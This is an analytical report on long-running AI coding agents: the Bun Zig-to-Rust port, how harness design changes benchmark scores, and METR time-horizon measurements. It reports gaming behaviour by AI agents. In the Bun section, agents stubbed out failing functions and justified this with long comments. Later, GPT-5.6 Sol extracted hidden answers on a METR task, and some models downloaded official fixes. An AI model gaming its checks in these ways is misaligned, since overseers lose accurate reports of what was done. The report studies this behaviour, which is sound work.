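The largest project started from a program that already worked. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner, who now works there, used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model. He therefore had a strong interest in the result, though he also published a detailed list of mistakes.

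The original program was a complete specification, because the Rust version had to do whatever the Zig version did. Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks, was written in a third language, so the same tests worked on both versions.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A second document recorded when the program should free each piece of data from memory. After a trial on three files, the harness applied the same procedure to all 1,448. One model instance translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Files averaged about 370 lines, so no instance needed much of Bun in its context.

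The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, at which point nothing compiled. The agents spent the remaining time working through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full round of automatic testing, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. For most of the 11 days, then, the agents could get their next task from an automatically generated list of remaining errors or failing tests.

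Sumner supervised throughout, reading the agents' output for problems and having Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, for example, agents sharing a folder were running Git commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands.

Later, agents instructed to make the code compile did so by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed that they also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject such code. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. The agents had followed their instructions too literally rather than forgotten them, and the tests would probably have exposed the missing functions only much later.

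By the end, every test passed on all the platforms Bun supports, and Sumner had checked that none had been skipped. The run cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

Two days after the new version was merged, the software blogger Jiacai Liu (2026) objected that no human had read all of the code. Liu also argued that tests cover only known behaviour and can miss mistakes in how a program handles errors, extreme inputs or several operations at once. Sumner says he read much of the code and checked that the reviewer agents were catching real differences.

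Later events gave Liu some support. By July, people had found 19 faults introduced by the translation, all of which Bun's developers have fixed. One affected only the release version of Bun, because Rust removes a certain kind of check from release versions and the translated check also contained a step that the program needed. But 19 known faults is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

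There is good outside evidence that the new version works. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own installed copy. In a later guide to code migrations, Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company used similar methods to port ten packages within a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

### What the successful runs have in common

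All three large projects had a fixed specification. C and the web have published standards, and the Bun project had the original program to follow. The agents therefore didn't have to decide what to build, which is a large part of many long human projects. Users also didn't change the requirements during the work, so the agents avoided one of the situations in which compaction is most likely to lose something important.

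They also had automatic ways to find mistakes. Suppose a project consists of $n$ small jobs, and a fresh session completes any one of them with probability $p$. If a test catches every failure and the harness tries again, the project needs about

$$\frac{n}{p}$$

sessions. With 1,000 jobs and a 50% success rate, that is 2,000 sessions. An agent that fails half the time can therefore finish a very long project, provided that the tests are reliable and the jobs stay separate. Neither condition held perfectly in the compiler project, where agents kept breaking code that had worked before.

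A specification may not be enough without such tests. The two long tasks in METR's evaluation came with specifications, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all ten attempts. METR scored the results by hand, so the agent probably had no complete test suite to guide it. But the tasks may have been too difficult anyway, and METR did not rerun them with tests.

Two of the projects also divided the work into short sessions. Carlini's 16 loops could have run for at most 5,376 hours in total over two weeks, so the nearly 2,000 sessions averaged 2.7 hours or less. Bun's agents translated one file at a time. Cursor's workers may have run for longer. After 46 hours, a display from one of its machines listed 232 finished tasks and 111 in progress. If 111 agents had been working throughout, each task would have taken about 15 hours on average. Even so, Cursor started each cycle afresh because its agents tended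 to drift.

Developers also chose these projects because they suited agents. Lin picked a browser partly because browsers have detailed standards and visible results, and Sumner wouldn't have tried the port without his test suite. Developers are more likely to write about runs that succeed. So we can't infer from these reports how often such runs succeed, or how agents would do on an average project of the same size.

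### What a long run says about one agent

The large projects show that a system of agents, tests, files and human supervision can keep working towards one goal for a week or two, even if the project does not fit in one context window or one agent's memory. No single agent in the compiler or Bun projects pursued the goal for that long. An agent would finish a small job and end its session, and the next would use the code and tests to work out what remained, so the repository provided most of the continuity.

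The single-agent runs are more relevant to one agent's coherence. They suggest that an agent with compaction can work for about a day without stopping, and the GPT-5.3-Codex run suggests that it can also stay on course. They don't show how often this happens. They also don't show that the agent would have kept going without tests, because both of OpenAI's accounts describe tests or other verification.

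These runs therefore don't show what happens on tasks without an automatic test, where the temporary-deficit and deep-limit readings differ most clearly. A more useful experiment would give one agent a week-long job with changing requirements and no test suite. The developers would publish the full record and the number of failed attempts, and someone else would judge the result.

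## Does a better harness make the same model more coherent?

The long runs in the previous section each paired one model with one harness, so we can't tell how much the harness contributed. A fairer test keeps the model fixed, changes the harness and repeats the same tasks. Researchers ran many such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, with very different results. Changing the harness raised one model's score on a set of puzzle games from 17.5% to 98.0%. On coding tasks, swapping harnesses often made no more difference than running the same harness twice.

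### A benchmark of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The board is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or reset. In one game, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and later levels need several ghosts to reach switches at the right moments.

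The benchmark compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level, $a$, with a typical human's, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. Forgetting a rule and rediscovering it therefore lowers an agent's score, even if it finishes the level. ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set.

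ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the mirror effect but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. In another game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions, although it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. It carried a version of this mistake into the second level and never recovered.

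### Keeping the model's reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced much of this kind of confusion to the harness. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game each time. GPT-5.5 may have kept reconsidering which game it was playing because it couldn't see its earlier conclusion. Opus 4.7's mistake about clicking looks different, since a better memory would have preserved the wrong theory too.

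The harness also truncated the history once it passed 175,000 characters. One board takes 4,096 characters, so the model could see about 42 boards at most. In a later study, agents needed more than 150 actions to finish even the shortest games they regularly completed.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning available at later steps, and with compaction instead of truncation. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

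The scoring formula magnifies gains like this. The agent could have tripled its score just by completing the same levels as before with 41% fewer actions. But it also got further, at least in that game, where it finished six levels.

OpenAI changed both settings together and published no score for either one alone, so compaction's share of the gain is unknown. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in several domains. Agents that kept only their latest reasoning scored as well as they did with their full history, and deleting the latest reasoning lowered their scores. Clearing reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code made no difference. An agent apparently needs its reasoning until the conclusions are recorded elsewhere. In a puzzle game played without files, the official harness may have been deleting the only complete record of those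 conclusions.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

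| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

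Reasoning effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter but matters a great deal under the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that has to rebuild its understanding from notes needs to reason more at each step. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens at the same effort.

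This comparison also changes two things at once. In the bottom row, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra does little or no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has little to retain, so most of that gain would have to come from compaction and from carrying the conversation forward.

In the Standard harness, setting reasoning effort to none oddly gives better results than setting it to low. This would also make sense if a model that can't think in private writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps. However, ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so the difference could be due to chance, and nobody has published a test of these explanations.

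### Searchable logs

Claude Opus 5's score rose similarly with a different kind of harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists an official score of 30.16%, measured at high reasoning effort only. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model completed every level when run in the company's open-source harness. According to TNW, Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia.

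The two Opus 5 scores come from different games. ARC Prize used the semi-private set, while Strands Agents mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, so the gain could be larger than it looks. But in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones (13.3%, compared with 7.8%), and anyone can study the public games before building a harness. The Strands Agents score is also self-reported.

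The Strands harness writes every board to a log file and gives Opus 5 tools to search the log and to write and run programs. The published code creates a new agent whenever the queue of planned moves runs out, so the files preserve the game's history between calls. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, so some of the improvement probably came not from restored memory but from calculating moves in code, which has little to do with coherence.

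A more careful experiment, in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the log from that of the code tools. It compared a standard coding agent with the same agent plus a log of every observation, action and outcome. Strands built on this design. Both versions could write code and save their own notes, so the log was the main difference. With a limit of 500 actions per game, adding the log raised GPT-5.5's score on the public games from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the gains ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 points.

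GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the log, already far above its official 0.43%, although the games were different. Ordinary coding tools and a harness that didn't discard the model's reasoning may account for more than half of the total improvement, and the log for the rest.

Several variations suggest that the log works as memory:

- When the researchers deleted the agent's own files after every call, the version without a log fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. The version with one scored 40.7%, almost the same as before.
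- Compacting at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000 did no harm to the agent with the log, but lowered the score of the agent without it.
- In a game where the agent steers two blocks through a maze, the log raised the average score from 34.2% to 100%. In games where the current board shows nearly everything a player needs, both versions did well.

Storing a log helped little unless the agent also had tools to search it. An agent that could only open and read the log's files scored 23.1%, about the same as an agent with every tool but no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. Logs could exceed 300,000 lines, so agents had to write programs to find what they needed.

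The benefit also grew as the history got longer. Fox and colleagues had agents play five games in a row of NetHack, a dungeon game that ends when the player dies, and kept the log from one game to the next. After the first game, the agents with the log were only slightly ahead. After five, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. If the advantage came only from better tools, it should have shown up in the first game.

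### Why ARC Prize keeps a minimal harness

ARC Prize gives every model the same interface so that it can compare them. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a model with such tools isn't taking quite the same test.

Another danger is that developers will tune a harness to the games. According to the website Noqta, ARC Prize tested a harness built around particular public games, and Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with it and 0% on another.

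OpenAI replied that no evaluation measures a model in isolation. On this view, discarding a model's reasoning is also a choice, and it especially disadvantages models that OpenAI trains and deploys with their reasoning retained. François Chollet, an ARC Prize co-founder, largely accepted the point about settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between developers less equal, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

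The Provider Adapter is closer to how people run agents, while the Standard harness is a stricter test of whether a model can decide for itself what it will need to remember. Neither score measures how an agent does on open-ended work, since the games have fixed rules and tell the agent which level it has reached.

### Little difference on coding tasks

In February 2026, METR compared its own simple harnesses with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has some subagents propose several actions and others rate them before it carries one out.

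METR estimated a time horizon for each combination of model and harness, then repeated the estimate on many random resamplings of the data (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, METR's harness, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million to check whether the smaller budget had held it back, and the time horizon barely changed. The commercial harnesses may still have been at a disadvantage, because their developers designed them for use with a person checking in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR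 suggests that the model may tend to avoid unchecking items on a to-do list. A plan that helps an agent stay on task can evidently also make it persist with a poor approach.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap approached statistical significance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40 between two of the harnesses, Goose and OpenCode.

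The true difference could be much smaller than 40-fold. Goose's reported totals average about 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly plausible for an agent that resends its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in how harnesses count tokens may have contributed to the gap.

The harnesses also affected how agents failed. When agents in Goose couldn't solve a task, they usually stopped without submitting a wrong answer. Agents in OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode more often ran out of time. These tendencies appeared with both models, so some early stopping probably comes from the harness rather than the model.

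### How much is just chance?

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even if nothing has changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and repeating many of the runs. They cut off internet access after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of their early attempts.

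On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating the same run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. The table shows how many tasks four of the models each solved, with commas separating repeated runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
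| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness was consistently best. OpenCode did best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but on a larger set of 445 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others. One likely reason is that Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the length limit, while OpenCode didn't. Nearly all the OpenCode attempts that ended at the limit failed.

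A comparison on only 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point difference about half the time. Single runs on a few dozen tasks are therefore weak evidence, whether they show a difference or not. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds large differences between harnesses running the same model on a public leaderboard, but those entries come from separate submissions, not a controlled experiment.

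Liu and Han also cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

### Two large gaps outside the games

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The benchmark's developers first ran Opus 4.5 in their own harness, CORE-Agent, and it scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the compiler project, then told them that the model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms the improvement, with a score of 78%. Correcting grading errors and removing an impossible task then raised the score to 95%, with no change of harness.

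The agent scored 95% and failed only two tasks, so the benchmark has about 44 tasks. A 36-point gap is about 16 tasks, which is far too many to be due to chance. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher in Claude Code, by 14 and 18 points. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower, but that is only about four tasks and could easily be noise.

The developers don't know why the gap is so large. They suggest two possible reasons, neither of which involves memory. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

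*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a gap of similar size in a comparison registered in advance. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of the two levels tested, Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by up to 28 points between a simple loop and two harnesses that plan before acting. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

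The simple loop used a web browser, while both planning harnesses used a search tool. For Opus, the clear difference was between the loop and the two planning harnesses, so the tools, rather than the planning, may have caused it.

### Did the old harness throw away something the agent needed?

The best-supported explanation is that a new harness helps a lot when the old one discarded information the agent needed and couldn't recover. ARC Prize's official harness discarded both reasoning and old boards. A simple coding harness like mini-SWE-agent keeps the entire history for as long as it fits, so a more elaborate harness has less to restore.

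Coding agents can also recover much of what they forget, because their work is in files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods in the same harness, using three models on long research and programming tasks. Starting compaction earlier made no measurable difference for the two models with million-token context windows, but GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse on one benchmark. None of the methods beat an ordinary summary, and methods that discarded more text lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points.

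The researchers attribute this resilience to the benchmarks, which have a fixed goal and leave the agent's progress on disk. The exception is a constraint that exists only in the conversation. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports similar results: frequent compaction left frontier models about as accurate on six benchmarks. Those results may also depend on what the tasks let agents recover.

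Compaction can match a context window twice as large. Li and colleagues took a model trained without compaction and tested it with a window of 160,000 tokens, then with a window of 80,000 tokens and up to three compactions. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 64.0% of tasks with the larger window and 62.8% with compaction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 22.1% with the larger window and 23.2% with compaction. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

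If this explanation is right, most of the improvement on the games came from letting GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra remember what they had already worked out. In that case, the official scores underestimated how coherently the models could act with that memory, which supports the temporary-deficit reading. The coding results suggest that once a harness preserves the history, further refinements add little. Any remaining incoherence must then come from how the model uses the information in its context.

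### Did the task overflow the context window?

Compaction can only help if a task fills the context window. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, so their tasks were a poor test of long-term memory. In the KernelBench experiment described earlier, runs did overflow the window, and compaction greatly improved the results.

But an agent that runs out of context won't necessarily solve the task if it's given compaction. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so an attempt ends when its history no longer fits in the context window. This happened to Qwen3.8-27B in 11 of 45 attempts on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, while the other two harnesses lost at most one attempt each this way. Most of the 11 were on tasks that Qwen also failed in both of the other harnesses, even though they gave it more room to continue.

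That result is closer to the deep-limit reading, which predicts longer runs with little extra success. A simpler explanation is that the bugs were too hard for the model and it filled its context window because it was stuck. The outcomes alone don't show whether the model lacked skill or was incoherent.

### Was the model trained to work in that harness?

Developers increasingly train models with their own tools, so moving a model to another harness could hurt its performance. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another. OpenAI's models learn to work with retained reasoning, which may be one reason they do so badly without it.

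Training doesn't explain the overall pattern. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's basic loop, and Opus 5.5 did equally well in all three harnesses on the hardest coding tasks. Fox and colleagues' log helped models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI without special training. Training probably matters more when the harness requires an unusual skill or removes something the model relies on.

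Deciding what to write down for later may be one such skill. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested it with puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC benchmark. After a break, the same puzzle rules returned on new boards, and each agent incurred penalties for wrong answers and for the examples it requested. An agent that remembered a rule could reduce both penalties.

When GLM-5.3 Flash chose what to keep in its notes, they cut these costs by 12% on rules it had already encountered, a saving not reliably different from zero. Expert instructions to check, save and reuse a program for each puzzle raised the saving to 74%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B saved almost nothing even with those instructions.

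The agents' notes gave little or no help on rules the agents had never seen. However, training Qwen's weights to imitate the larger model's play in the same harness cut Qwen's costs on unseen rules by 29%.

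## Do newer models need less scaffolding?

The comparisons in the previous section changed the harness while keeping the same model. Other tests change the model and either keep the harness or remove parts of it. If incoherence is a temporary weakness, newer models should stay coherent with less scaffolding, even as tasks get longer. Anthropic tested this with its own harness across three models. METR has measured a longer series of models, mostly in simple harnesses.

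### Context anxiety came and went

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) is an early account of context anxiety from outside Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that was aware of its own context window, and Cognition had to rework its agent Devin around the new behaviour. As the window filled, the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It consistently gave very precise estimates of how many tokens remained, but they were too low.

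Telling the model at the start of a conversation not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so Cognition repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt. Cognition also switched on a window of one million tokens but let the agent use only 200,000 of them, and the agent then behaved normally. It had no more usable room than under an ordinary limit of 200,000, so it had apparently been stopping early because of its estimate of the space left, not a real shortage.

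Anthropic had used context resets to deal with the anxiety. When it ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone, and Anthropic says the resets had become "dead weight". This comparison is close to ideal because it tests a new model in an unchanged harness, although Anthropic gives no scores.

The example supports the temporary-deficit reading less than it seems to. Cognition lists context anxiety among behaviours it had not noticed in earlier models, so Sonnet 4.5 probably picked it up in training, and the resets were partly a remedy for this new fault. Causes of early stopping can evidently appear as well as disappear between models, and when one appears, the newer model needs more scaffolding than the one it replaces.

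Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to files without being asked, and Cognition considered replacing some of its own memory management with them. But the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when Devin relied on them alone. The agent sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

### Removing one part at a time

The harness that built the game maker already ran without context resets, but Rajasekaran wanted a simpler and cheaper one. He first cut the harness back radically and tried several new ideas at the same time. The result didn't perform as well as the original, and he couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered.

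He then removed one part at a time and reviewed the effect on the finished product. This makes it easier to see what each part contributes, but it can miss the contribution of parts that do the same job. For example, if a detailed plan and a strict evaluator both stop the builder from leaving features out, removing only one might do little damage even though removing both could do a lot.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work and had reason to expect that it would need less scaffolding, because it planned more carefully and retrieved information from long contexts much better. Rajasekaran removed the stages and had the evaluator check the whole program at the end of the build instead of after each stage. He kept the planner because, without it, the builder started coding straight from the short request and produced an application with fewer features.

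| Part of the harness | Earlier harness, Sonnet 4.5 | Game maker, Opus 4.5 | Music program, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Between sessions | None | None |
| Division of the work | One feature per session | One feature per stage | None |
| Planning | An initializer's list of features | A planner | A planner |
| Checking | The coding agent tests its own work | An evaluator after every stage | An evaluator after the whole build |

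Over three models, then, the harness lost its resets and its stages but gained a separate evaluator and a more ambitious planner.

### The music program

Rajasekaran tested the simpler harness with a one-sentence request for a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing songs. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124. The builder worked for more than two of those hours without the work being divided into stages, and Rajasekaran judged that it stayed coherent throughout. The logs showed that it planned the application well, built an AI agent into it and tested that agent before handing over.

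The evaluator praised the design but found that several central features were only for show. A user couldn't drag a clip of sound along the timeline. The synthesiser had no knobs, the drum machine had no pads, and the effects had no graphical controls. The specification explicitly called for all of these. The second check found the faulty record button mentioned earlier, and also found that a user couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

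The finished program did have a working timeline, mixer and playback controls. Rajasekaran made a short piece of music by giving instructions to the built-in agent, which chose the tempo and key, wrote a melody and a drum track, adjusted the volume levels and added reverb.

Opus 4.6 could apparently do without the stages that had kept the work in manageable pieces, since the builder stayed on task for two hours. But it produced a music program in which users couldn't move clips, so it still couldn't be relied on to determine whether its work was complete.

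However, Anthropic published no run of this request using Opus 4.5 without stages or Opus 4.6 with them, so Opus 4.5 might have managed without stages too. The music program took less time and money than the game maker, but they are different products, so the saving can't be attributed to the model or the simpler harness.

### Twelve times the time horizon in a year

METR's time horizons are quantitative and cover many more models. They are also some evidence about coherence, because of how METR defines a long task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, since separate people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent that forgets its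 earlier attempts should do badly on such a task.

The harness stayed roughly the same. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most models ran in one standard METR harness, with slight changes for two of them. METR does choose a harness for each new model after a small trial, and it moved its tests to different software in January 2026. But when METR (2026) ran the same tasks on the old and new software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 56 minutes on one and 57 on the other. The comparison in the previous section also found no clear difference from using commercial harnesses.

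| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
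| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Time horizons grew twelvefold between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 100 days. That surprised even people who follow these figures closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take that figure literally, because the test has few long tasks left that such a model fails.

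A longer time horizon could come from greater skill as well as greater coherence. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the increase mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is close to what this report means by coherence, since an agent has to notice that an approach has failed and remember not to repeat it, but METR does not score that ability separately.

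### How far to trust the numbers

In March 2026, METR (2026) lowered recent time horizons by up to 20% to correct a mistake in how it fitted success curves. The fitting software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the time horizon came out too long. The table's figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the figures for the four models above it date from January, before the correction.

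The correction showed how much a strong model's estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which also flattened its curve. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved.

The set of tasks matters more. It has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. METR timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Leaving out public tasks, which models may have seen, reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them. Adjusting for errors in the task lengths as well gives 5 hours 20 minutes, which is still more than five times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These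 adjustments made little difference to earlier models.

The trend also holds in two outside analyses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past this range, so the effect doesn't apply to the gains since then. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic timing error could change an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which is a reasonable correction, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer.

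By June 2026, the method gave no usable figure for the newest models. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its simple ReAct harness and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in that harness. On one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Cheating isn't necessarily a sign of incoherence, and neither compaction nor a notes file would prevent it.

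### Later results on less tidy work

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of these limits. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

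Such tasks are directly relevant to whether agents have a deep limit, because software can't check the results. But the failures look like poor judgement and don't show that the agents forgot, drifted or gave up.

Progress on real work has been substantial too, from a much lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that agents completed without help:

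| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Both the models and the tools around them may have changed between those dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer models. The kind of work also mattered. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models.

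Agents perform far below the level METR's figures would suggest. Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, yet four months later OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what agents can do at work. METR partly agrees. Its tasks are self-contained, and a METR researcher notes in a list of the measure's limits (METR, 2026) that none involve repeated exchanges with a person, whereas most months-long projects require collaboration. The researcher also puts time horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. METR's trend is therefore good evidence that models have improved in simple harnesses, but it doesn't reliably indicate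 how long a job people could give them.

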